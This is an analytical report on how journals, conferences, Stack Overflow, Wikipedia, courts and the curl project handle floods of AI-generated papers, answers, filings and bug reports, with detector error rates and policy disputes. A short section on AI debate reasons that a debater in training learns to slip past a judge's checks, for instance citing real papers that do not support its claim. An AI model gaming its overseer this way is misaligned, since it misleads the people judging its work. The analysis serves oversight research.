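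To handle all this screening, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60. This kept the load on deputy editors and reviewers about the same, although some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The abstracts of nearly all the papers it has published still look human-written.

*Organization Science* kept up with submissions by recruiting more people to check them. A prestigious journal can do this more easily than most, and its new editors may have less time to review for other journals.

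Authors it rejects can also submit to other journals. Of the rejected papers that scored above 70%, Gartenberg and colleagues found 1.9% published in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those that scored below 15%. None of the high-scoring papers appeared in a leading journal. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it would be worrying if it held up in a larger sample.

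### Whether each author is writing more

One journal's records can't show whether individual researchers are producing more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted authors as AI users from the first abstract that a detector flagged, and compared them with similar authors who had not started using AI.

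Starting to use AI was associated with a 36.2% increase in the papers researchers posted on arXiv, which covers fields including physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 52.9% on bioRxiv, a biology server, and 59.8% on SSRN, which is mainly for social science. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase on bioRxiv was 89.3%, probably because AI saves the most effort for people writing in a second language.

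The method may exaggerate these effects. Somebody who writes five papers in a year is more likely to have one flagged by the detector than somebody who writes one, so authors may seem to take up AI just when their output was rising anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown causation. On the other hand, their data end in mid-2024, and later AI systems can do much more of the work.

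Their study also found, as Achim notes, that sophisticated prose has gone from a good sign to a bad one in papers written with AI. They measured sophistication by the length of the sentences and words in each abstract, and used publication by June 2024 as a rough indicator of quality. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes something similar in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026). She says AI makes articles sound better, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there."

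Gartenberg and colleagues use the same readability formula but count long words and sentences as bad writing, so their claim that writing quality has fallen depends on a choice that other researchers might not make. Both groups agree that AI-assisted papers are harder to read and that the most complex ones tend to do worst.

### Why reviewers are harder to find

Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to a 2026 report by Silverchair, ScholarOne's owner, as summarised in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* says the fall took place between 2018 and 2025, and that editors now need 4.5 invitations to get one reviewer, up from 2.3.

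The number of people agreeing to review at least held steady between 2018 and 2024, though editors had to send far more invitations to find them. The share of invitations accepted fell from 43% to 22%, but the number of invitations more than doubled. If editors sent 100 invitations in 2018 and 200 in 2024, then 43 people agreed in 2018 and 44 in 2024. The pool of possible reviewers also grew by 54%, so unless invitations roughly tripled, the average person in the pool now agrees to fewer reviews.

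Editors may also be asking the wrong people. Silverchair reports that the search methods editors use most get the worst response, while people who already have a relationship with the journal are the most likely to accept. NISO notes that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Every refusal leads to another invitation, which may go to someone even less suitable. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who say no or never reply.

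AI cannot have started this decline, because Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) dates the change in reviewers' behaviour to 2020, well before ChatGPT. There is also no obvious backlog among accepted papers, since the time from submission to acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018. This is weak evidence that reviewers are coping, because it leaves out rejected papers and faster decisions could mean less careful reviews.

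### Reviews written by AI

More than half of the reviewers in Silverchair's 2026 survey said they used AI in reviewing. This can mean anything from correcting grammar to having AI write the whole report. Pangram, using its own detector, classed 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to Manusights (2026). Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a serious problem.

The detector seems to produce few false alarms. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test by two economists in which it flagged fewer than one in a thousand human-written texts. At that rate, no more than one of the 210 reviews flagged per thousand could be a false alarm. But reviews are harder to classify when a person judged the paper, made rough notes and asked AI to turn them into prose. The detector also can't show whether the reviewer read the paper.

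ICLR responded by using detectors only to flag papers and reviews for examination by its area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing. It acted only if they found concrete evidence of a violation, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who had posted such material could have their own papers rejected. This human check protects people from a detector's mistakes but gives the area chairs more work.

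At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of recent reviews show some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. They found little evidence that AI-written reviews affected decisions, and think editors probably ignored them. If so, an editor who receives one AI-written review and two human ones is using only two reviews.

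These findings don't show that AI-written reviews miss more errors, since a review can concentrate on theory and still be right. AI-written reviews would have to miss more errors to start the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe, in which careless reviewing attracts weaker papers.

### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 NeurIPS required authors in its position paper track, which publishes arguments for a point of view, to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. The track's chairs checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-writing detector that normally divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and checks each one for AI writing. NeurIPS (2026) reported that Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%. The share was 8.2% a year earlier.

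These numbers depend heavily on the length of the passages. When the chairs used passages of about 100 words, the share of papers with every passage flagged fell to 2.2%. But shorter passages also made the detector less sensitive. As a test, the chairs had ChatGPT write ten complete papers, and none of them had every passage flagged at that length. The true share of AI-written papers could therefore be well above 2.2%.

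The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright. For another 123, they asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, that the authors had worked out the substance themselves. To test for false alarms, the chairs had edited ten passages from pre-ChatGPT papers with AI, in ways the rules permitted. The detector flagged none, but ten passages are too few to rule out a problem, since a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of such passages would still flag none out of ten about 11% of the time. More reassuringly, it flagged fewer than half the passages in each of 159 complete papers from a 2022 conference.

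The 178 papers were rejected without anyone having to judge whether they were sound. The chairs argue that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers to do checking the authors should have done, so rejecting these papers saves reviewers' time. But the rule will also remove some good papers, and it does nothing about bad arguments that people wrote themselves. The findings are good evidence that authors' habits changed between 2025 and 2026, but they don't measure how many bad arguments the track received.

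### Invented references

AI systems sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Dahl worries that an author, or a reviewer who relies on AI, may not notice an invented reference. ICLR treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them.

References take far less work to check than arguments, because a person or a program can look up each one. Invented references are therefore a useful measure of how carefully authors check AI's work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite more recent work than other authors do, and no more of the most famous papers. But they counted only references they could confirm as real and are studying invented ones separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Even a low rate of invented references wouldn't prove that the arguments were sound, since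 a flawed proof like Kempe's could have had a perfect reference list.

### Other explanations for the growth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They caution that the fact that AI makes papers easier to produce does not by itself show that it caused the rise in submissions.

Journals were already growing before ChatGPT. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 20% during the pandemic. Across ScholarOne, output rose by 39% in the medical and health sciences and 63% in the social sciences between 2019 and 2024. Silverchair suggests the higher level may be permanent. But a steady trend from before 2022 would not explain why growth on the platform rose from 17% to 33% in a year.

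Submissions may also have grown simply because there are more researchers. Authors at Chinese institutions published just over 30% of ScholarOne's articles in 2024, and their share has been growing since 2021. New researchers can review papers as well as write them, so their arrival need not cause a shortage of reviewers if editors invite them. But having more researchers cannot explain why the same author would write more, so it is only part of the explanation if Kusumegi and colleagues' estimates are even roughly right.

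AI seems to have increased submissions more where career pressure to publish is stronger. Many business schools judge their staff by publications in a University of Texas at Dallas list of 24 journals, which includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in these journals had risen strongly after the list appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 0.1 more per school in the first group than in the second, or about 1.2 more papers a year.

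Almost all of this difference came from papers scoring above 15% for AI writing. Submissions with little or no AI writing rose at the same rate in both groups. The pressure to publish had existed for years, so AI probably made it easier to act on. When Gartenberg and colleagues leave out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference falls by a third and is only weakly significant.

AI has probably caused a substantial part of the recent growth in submissions, but nobody can yet say how much. Reviewers were already hard to find, and AI has made the problem worse by adding papers. So far, editors seem to have prevented a general breakdown by rejecting more papers early and, in at least one case, recruiting more colleagues. This supports the pessimists' claim that volume strains human checking, but not the stronger claim that volume has already overwhelmed it.

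### Measuring errors in accepted papers

Whether submissions have outrun reviewers depends on the share of accepted papers that contain serious errors, and on whether that share is rising. Submission counts are not enough to answer the question. If editors rejected every additional bad paper, they might be more tired, but readers would be no worse off.

Retractions are a poor measure of whether submissions have outrun reviewers. A paper from 2025 has had less time to attract criticism than one from 2019, and better error-finding tools could increase retractions even if papers were improving.

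A fairer test would take random samples of papers accepted in, say, 2019 and 2025, remove the dates, and have the same specialists review each paper for the same amount of time. The organisers could plant known errors in some papers to see how many the specialists missed. The samples would need to include small journals, where submissions have grown fastest and editors have the least help.

Detecting a rise in serious errors would take a lot of work. Suppose 5% of accepted papers had a serious error in 2019 and 8% in 2025. The specialists would need to check about 1,050 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance. At 10 hours per paper, this would take 21,000 hours, nearly two months' work for all the reviewers at the invented journal.

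If the error rate had not risen, editors would have handled the extra submissions without lowering standards, though readers would still see more bad papers in total if journals accepted more. If it had risen only at small journals, the main problem would be too few editorial staff there. If it had also risen at well-staffed, selective journals, that would be much stronger evidence that human checking cannot keep up.

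## How Stack Overflow and Wikipedia handled plausible but wrong AI text

Unlike journals, which check papers before publishing them, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, publish first and rely on volunteers to correct errors afterwards. Bad AI text therefore reaches their readers immediately. On both sites, the volunteers at first judged AI text by its content, but they ended up deleting much of it because AI had written it.

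### How the two sites normally correct errors

Anyone with an account can post an answer on Stack Overflow. Readers vote it up or down, and answers with higher scores normally appear nearer the top. Upvotes also earn the author reputation points, which unlock privileges. Readers can explain a mistake in a comment, and the author or somebody else can then edit the answer. Moderators, most of them elected volunteers, deal mainly with spam, abuse and cheating, and usually leave technical accuracy to the voters. Downvotes are supposed to push wrong answers down the page, which works if enough competent people read each answer.

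Wikipedia editors can undo a change with a click or two (a revert). If someone objects, the editors argue about it on the article's talk page, and whoever wants to keep a claim has to provide a source. An administrator can delete an article immediately if it clearly breaks certain rules (speedy deletion). Otherwise an editor can propose deletion, which goes ahead if nobody objects, or start a public discussion that normally lasts a week. People who disagree with the result can appeal.

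Reverting works well against crude vandalism. Writing an insult into an article takes a minute and removing it takes seconds, and since 2007 programs have removed a lot of vandalism automatically. A fluent paragraph with five references takes much longer to check, because the editor has to look up all five before knowing whether to revert it.

### The ban of December 2022

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within days people were pasting thousands of its answers into Stack Overflow. The moderators banned them in December. In their announcement, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, they called the answers "substantially harmful" because too few were correct.

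According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators also wrote in the announcement that somebody who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to see that it was bad, and that thousands of such answers had "swamped" the volunteers. They therefore banned all ChatGPT answers, including those that would otherwise have been acceptable.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, give some idea of how long it takes to check AI answers. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the human answers that the askers had accepted. Labelling the answers took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes each, although this included noting padding and other faults as well as errors.

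Researchers found errors in 52% of the AI answers. Very few of the mistakes in the code were syntax errors, which a computer would flag immediately. Almost half involved wrong logic and 39% involved misusing a function or library, so the code often looked fine until somebody ran it or thought it through.

AI answers were wrong on 45% of the most viewed questions in the sample, which averaged nearly 29,000 views, and on 58% of the least viewed, which averaged 42. This is a problem for a site that corrects errors by voting, because the errors were most common where the fewest people would notice them.

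### What readers missed

Kabir and colleagues also showed pairs of answers, one human and one from ChatGPT, to 12 programmers, 11 of them students. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run the code or search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Most who were fooled found the answers thorough, easy to read and insightful.

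The readers still preferred the human answer in 65% of cases. When they preferred the AI answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had got five of the researchers' eight chosen questions wrong, so picking AI answers at random would have produced wrong ones about 63% of the time. The readers preferred an AI answer only about twenty times, so the difference could easily be chance. It is still worrying that their preference for an AI answer was no sign that it was correct.

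The same readers could tell which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, mostly from its formal style, length and odd mistakes. So they were considerably better at recognising AI text than at recognising a wrong answer. This suggests why moderators would rather judge where an answer came from than whether it is correct, though moderators have a harder task than these readers did. The readers knew that exactly one answer in each pair came from AI, whereas a moderator looks at a single answer that a person may well have written.

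The findings are about a model from 2023, so the 52% doesn't measure the error rate of current systems. There is also no comparable figure for humans, because the researchers compared raw AI output with answers that had already been accepted, not with everything people post.

### The dispute over evidence

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI text. In the full order, which it kept private until that July, Stack Exchange (2023) reported testing AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly attributed 32% of these posts to AI, with a margin of error of 6 points. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced this to about 12%.

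Even a 12% false-alarm rate is far too high when humans write most posts. Suppose people submit 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-written, and the detectors catch all 100. The last row uses the upper limit for Pangram's false-alarm rate from the test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite.

| Human posts wrongly flagged | Human authors accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 288 | 74% |
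| 12% | 108 | 52% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 1% |

Stack Exchange also worried about which users were being accused of using AI. It cited research in which detectors misclassified 45–80% of texts by non-native English speakers. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many.

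From then on, moderators could act against AI use only if the author freely admitted it or had left in an obvious giveaway, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. They could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason. In effect, the company was asking its volunteers to go back to judging content, which they had already said they didn't have time to do.

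Moderators disputed the company's reasoning. Several said they had relied on detectors little or not at all. If so, the detectors' error rates are weak evidence of how often moderators were wrong. One commenter pointed out that a country may have more suspensions simply because more people there use ChatGPT. The company's figures can't rule this out, since nobody knew how much AI text each country's users had posted.

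Moderators went on strike on 5 June. DevClass, a software news site, reported that they felt unable to protect the quality of the sites and complained that nobody had properly consulted them. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), a company vice president described the strikers as a small number of moderators, 22%. One of the strikers replied that they included most, if not all, of the busiest moderation teams.

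The two sides reached a settlement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove a post as AI-written if it showed one strong sign, which practically never occurs in human writing, or several weak ones. Company staff could ask moderators to explain a decision. Stack Exchange left the list of signs out of the published policy at the moderators' request, because posters who knew the signs could avoid them. The company also agreed to warn people when they pasted text into the answer box, since many of those caught hadn't known about the ban.

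Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content was still in force in November 2025, after the strike had ended. The site's help page, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, said that users who posted such content would usually lose both the post and any reputation earned from it. The rules on sister sites vary. Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles* would require a reference for AI text across the network and let each site ban it entirely.

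DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the company's trial of AI answers on three small sites, where the answers stay hidden until an experienced user has checked and approved them. The answers are known to come from AI, and people can check them all because the organisers control how many there are.

### Where the questions went

Stack Overflow received 1,442 questions in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). At its peak in March 2014, it received 207,204 in a month. The evidence suggests that the decline was due more to people asking chatbots instead than to bad AI answers ruining the site.

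Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. Annual questions fell 29%, from 1.88 million in 2018 to 1.34 million in 2022. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderation. Questions then fell much faster, to 109,000 in 2025, 92% below the 2022 total.

Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 to see which kinds disappeared first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, about 1,700 a month. This would fit people taking routine questions to a chatbot and bringing unusual ones to Stack Overflow. If bad answers had been driving people away, those with unusual questions should have left too, unless they had nowhere else to go.

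None of this evidence, including the question counts, measures the damage from bad answers. Measuring it would require checking random samples of the answers visible on the site before and after ChatGPT's release. The ban may have prevented most of the damage, or there may have been little to prevent.

As users leave Stack Overflow for chatbots, more errors could also go uncorrected, even if the chatbots' answers are as good as the site's. When somebody posts a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, one reader's comment can warn everyone who finds the page later. A chatbot gives its wrong answer in a private conversation, so a user who spots the error leaves no warning for the next person who asks.

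### Wikipedia's cleanup project and deletion rule

Wikipedia took longer than Stack Overflow to adopt strict rules. In 2023 its editors considered a ban on AI too harsh, because some experienced contributors found AI useful for first drafts. That year a group of editors set up WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair or remove poor AI text. They also wrote a public guide to the signs of AI text, such as promotional words like "breathtaking", too many dashes, and curly quotation marks where people usually type straight ones.

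In the best-known measurement of the problem, researchers at Princeton University ran detectors on about 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles written before this generation of AI, and the detectors flagged about 5% of the new ones. Perhaps 30 of those 150 or so articles were false alarms, which leaves roughly 4% that contained a lot of AI text. The true share could be higher, since the detectors also miss some. Several flagged articles promoted a business or a political cause, while in others the author had probably used AI only to help with the writing.

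Even at four per cent, these articles took up a lot of time. One volunteer who reviews drafts complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and others described invented references that took a long time to sort out. A week of discussion was clearly too long for an article that might have taken a minute to produce.

In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors therefore made AI-written articles eligible for speedy deletion if they show a sign that nobody reviewed the text before posting it. The article might contain a phrase meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or cite works that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Stylistic signs such as dashes are not enough on their own. An administrator can delete an article that meets these conditions without establishing which of its claims are false.

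This test is narrower and fairer than Stack Overflow's. A non-native speaker may write in a formal style that resembles ChatGPT's, but is very unlikely to leave a chatbot's greeting at the top of an article. However, the rule misses AI text that its author has tidied up. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the cleanup project, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" because less obvious cases still go through the week-long discussion.

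The editors went further in March 2026 and banned using AI to write or rewrite article text. People may still use it to copy-edit their own writing and to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. To help with enforcement, the site has one filter, in use since December 2025, that looks for edits that may contain AI text, and another, added in September 2026, for references that may have come from AI. Since 24 September 2026, the English site has also warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden markings.

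### What judging by origin saves

Both communities switched from checking whether each claim was true to checking who or what wrote it, which is easier. If a moderator can recognise a typical AI answer in two minutes, sorting 1,000 answers by origin takes about 33 hours, while finding their errors would take about 400. Conference organisers who reject papers because of AI writing save reviewers' time in the same way.

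The moderator deletes good answers along with bad ones. If a share *e* of AI answers is wrong, deleting them all unread does more good than harm when

*e × harm done by a wrong answer > (1 − e) × benefit of a right answer.*

At the 52% error rate of 2023, this holds even if a wrong answer does slightly less harm than a right one does good. If only 5% of answers are wrong, it holds only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. A rule that was sensible in 2023 could become wasteful as AI improves, even if moderators identify AI text perfectly.

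Stack Overflow's help pages, as summarised by DevClass, contain a good reply to this. Anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere, so a correct one adds little to the site. The benefit on the right-hand side of the formula is then close to zero, and the ban can make sense even for a very accurate AI. The argument is weaker for Wikipedia, where a correct, well-sourced article on a neglected subject would be useful to many readers whoever wrote it. The formula also leaves out the hours volunteers would spend separating good AI text from bad.

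### Whether the method survives better imitation

A text's origin is easy to judge only while AI text is recognisable. Most of the strong signs come from carelessness. An author who reads the text once can delete the chatbot's greeting, and one who looks up the references can replace those that don't exist. Wikipedia's public guide helps editors, but people can also use it to learn what to remove. Stack Overflow avoids this by keeping its list secret, but the people accused can't easily argue against evidence they haven't seen.

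Evasion is harmless when authors can escape deletion only by checking the references and correcting the text, since that is the work the rule was meant to save volunteers. But people can also remove the signs of AI use without improving the content. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students edit Wikipedia, warned in January 2026 that AI text often makes claims its cited sources don't support. Somebody has to read the source to discover that, so a program that only confirms that the source exists will let the text through.

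Better detectors may postpone the problem. If detectors had wrongly flagged only one in a thousand human-written posts, Stack Exchange would have had little reason to issue its 2023 order. But detectors don't measure whether a post is correct, and once most people write with some help from AI, a positive result will be weak evidence about a post's quality.

Judging text by its origin has let Stack Overflow and Wikipedia cope with the volume of AI text for now, and has let volunteers remove careless AI text sooner. It doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, which are just as hard to refute whether a person or a machine wrote them.

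### Why a debate judge cannot do the same

In AI debate, the judge knows that both arguments come from AI. Distrust of AI applies equally to both and gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other, and rejecting everything an AI wrote would end the debate. The judge therefore has to decide whether the arguments themselves are sound, which is the task the volunteers gave up.

The judge has help that the volunteers lacked, because the opposing debater is also looking for the mistake. The 12 programmers had to find ChatGPT's mistakes alone in 20 minutes.

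In principle, a judge can still use signs of carelessness. If one debater cites a paper that doesn't exist, the judge can quickly check this and count it against that debater. But this sign will probably stop working during training, because a debater that loses whenever it invents a reference will learn to cite real papers, including some that don't support its claim.

Keeping the list of signs secret wouldn't prevent this. A person who posts on Stack Overflow sees a few deletions at most and can only guess at the reasons, but an AI debater in training receives thousands of verdicts. Each one adjusts it slightly towards whatever the judge accepts, even if nobody tells it the rule.

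## How courts and software security teams coped when every claim needed an answer

Judges and software security teams can't safely dismiss a claim without checking it, whereas a journal editor can reject a paper without review and a Stack Overflow moderator can delete an unchecked answer. Somebody who files a clumsy lawsuit may still have been wronged, and a badly written bug report may describe a security hole that criminals could use. So even worthless filings and reports take up somebody's time.

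### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 decisions in November 2026. The number of decisions per quarter fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 during the year, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, and he doesn't think invented citations are a major problem for the courts.

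Part of the fall may not be real. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin apparently found more than 200 of the older decisions after that, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

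Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number of filings with invented citations is higher: many fakes go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The database also can't be used to measure how often lawyers use AI to make bad arguments from real cases.

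### More lawsuits without lawyers

Invented citations are probably a small part of the extra work that AI makes for judges. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, leaving out those brought by prisoners. For years, people without lawyers had brought about 11% of these cases. In the 2025 fiscal year they brought 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the numbers behind this:

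| Year | New federal suits by people without lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | about 23,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |
| 2026 (up to May) | 29,323 |

The 2025 figure is 80% above the old average. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that these cases also contain more motions, which are requests that a judge has to decide. FindLaw reports that docket entries, the records of everything filed or decided in a case, grew by more than 158%. If both figures are right, the average case now has more entries too.

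It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove their conclusion that AI is driving it. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise in about 2.8 million filings after allowing for earlier trends, which confirms the rise but not its cause. The best evidence that AI contributed is that the increase is concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which chatbots write well, and is absent from more complex ones.

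FindLaw also reports that 18% of the 2026 complaints that Shah and Levy sampled tested positive for AI writing. At that rate, AI would have written about 7,500 of the 41,490 complaints in 2025, but that year's total was 18,500 above the old average. Either the detector misses many AI-written complaints, or many of the new litigants took advice from AI but wrote their own complaints, or something else brought them to court.

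Detectors can't yet settle how many complaints are drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that somebody had used AI. They then estimated that AI-assisted drafting in the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

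People without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that they still very rarely win. A judge who dismissed all their suits unread would therefore usually reach the right result, but if 4% of the 2025 suits deserved to win, about 1,700 people would lose cases they should have won.

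### Who found the errors

In May 2026 Jerry Edwards Jr, a trial judge in Louisiana, was reviewing a lawyer's motion to keep evidence out of an injury case when he found seven quotations that either weren't in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already found other fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer had asked Claude, an AI chatbot, to correct them and then filed the result without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course, but granted part of the motion. A judge who finds an invented quotation still has to assess the rest of the argument, because it may be right.

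In an Indian case, a lawyer for one party questioned a tribunal's citations after it had ruled. According to Charlotin's entry, a company tribunal in Mumbai cited several Supreme Court judgments when it put Essel Infraprojects into insolvency proceedings. A suspended director took the case to the Supreme Court, where his counsel said that only two of the cited judgments were verifiable. On 5 May 2026 the court asked for a sworn list of the disputed citations. Nobody had yet established that AI was responsible.

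Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with a confirmed case on the same day. In *Payne v. State*, Charlotin attributes two invented cases and two misrepresented ones to both the prosecutor and the trial judge. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. It also imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it and 12 hours of legal training. The appeal process worked here, but similar errors may well survive in rulings that nobody challenged.

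### Sanctions and pre-filing orders

Courts punish invented citations with anything from a warning to a fine or a complaint to the lawyer's professional body, and they can also strike out the document. Charlotin's 50 latest entries as of 8 May 2026 suggest that financial penalties fall mainly on lawyers. Of the 18 decisions about lawyers, nine list a financial penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. None of the 28 decisions about people without lawyers lists one, and more than half of those people received a warning.

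This leniency is understandable, since many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer and didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case. But it means that sanctions do little to deter the group whose filings have grown fastest. Sanctions also come only after someone has checked the filing. They may make lawyers more careful over time, but they don't give judges back the hours already spent checking.

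Some rules try to move the work of checking citations back to the person filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

American courts can issue a pre-filing order against a person who repeatedly brings baseless cases. The person then needs a judge's permission before filing anything new. Courts normally give a warning and a chance to respond first, and they try to restrict only the kind of claim the person has abused, because everyone has a right to go to court. The order is rather like a journal's submission quota, but it applies to one person and only after misuse.

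A pre-filing order saves people from having to answer each new suit, although someone at the court still has to read the requests for permission to file. It doesn't help when thousands of people each file one weak case, where limiting the length of filings may be more useful. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland imposed page limits on a self-represented litigant who had cited an invented case.

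### curl and its bug bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and printers use it, and Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded the project, estimates that there are thirty billion installations. A serious flaw in curl could therefore do a great deal of damage, and the people who have to find out whether a reported flaw is real are a handful of experienced volunteers and employees.

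In April 2019 the curl project began paying people who reported vulnerabilities, meaning bugs that an attacker could exploit. The bounty worked well for years. By the time it ended, it had paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, writes that more than 15% of reports used to be confirmed. In 2025 fewer than 5% were, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, instead of six or seven.

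Many of the new reports were made up by AI. A typical one, shown in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a function that didn't exist and a debugging session and crash that never happened. A report like this can take minutes to produce. In 2025 the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Stenberg says in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

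The team tried to discourage bad reports before it stopped paying for reports altogether. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but even an honest answer doesn't show whether the bug is real. It also banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent in AI rubbish. These penalties might frighten a professional with a reputation, but someone hoping for quick money under a made-up username has little to lose. Stenberg writes that the reputation system on HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, wasn't enough to keep the rubbish out.

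The project received seven reports in one sixteen-hour period in January 2026, and dealing with them took a good while. Some described real bugs, but none turned out to be a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Daniel's week, January 16*. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. Stenberg had considered charging reporters a fee instead, but thought it would create administrative work and keep out some people with real findings.

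He suspected that money was a large part of the problem. It can't have been the only cause, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

### What came after the payments

The worthless reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but more reports were arriving than ever. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025 and the share confirmed at 15–16%. Almost every report now involved AI.

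Stenberg gives most of the credit for this change to better AI tools. He told readers on LinkedIn, as quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, that countless other projects had seen the same change, many of them not on HackerOne. Removing the incentive by ending the bounty may have helped, but it can't explain the change in projects that did nothing differently.

Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reports that in 2025 the team received a report every 50 hours, or about 15 a month. By April 2026 it was receiving one a day, of which 15–16% were vulnerabilities and about 30% were ordinary bugs. That works out to about five confirmed vulnerabilities, nine ordinary bugs and 16 reports that were neither in a typical month. The average report was much better than in 2025, but the team had no fewer wrong ones to read, because those 16 roughly equal all the reports it received in a month of 2025.

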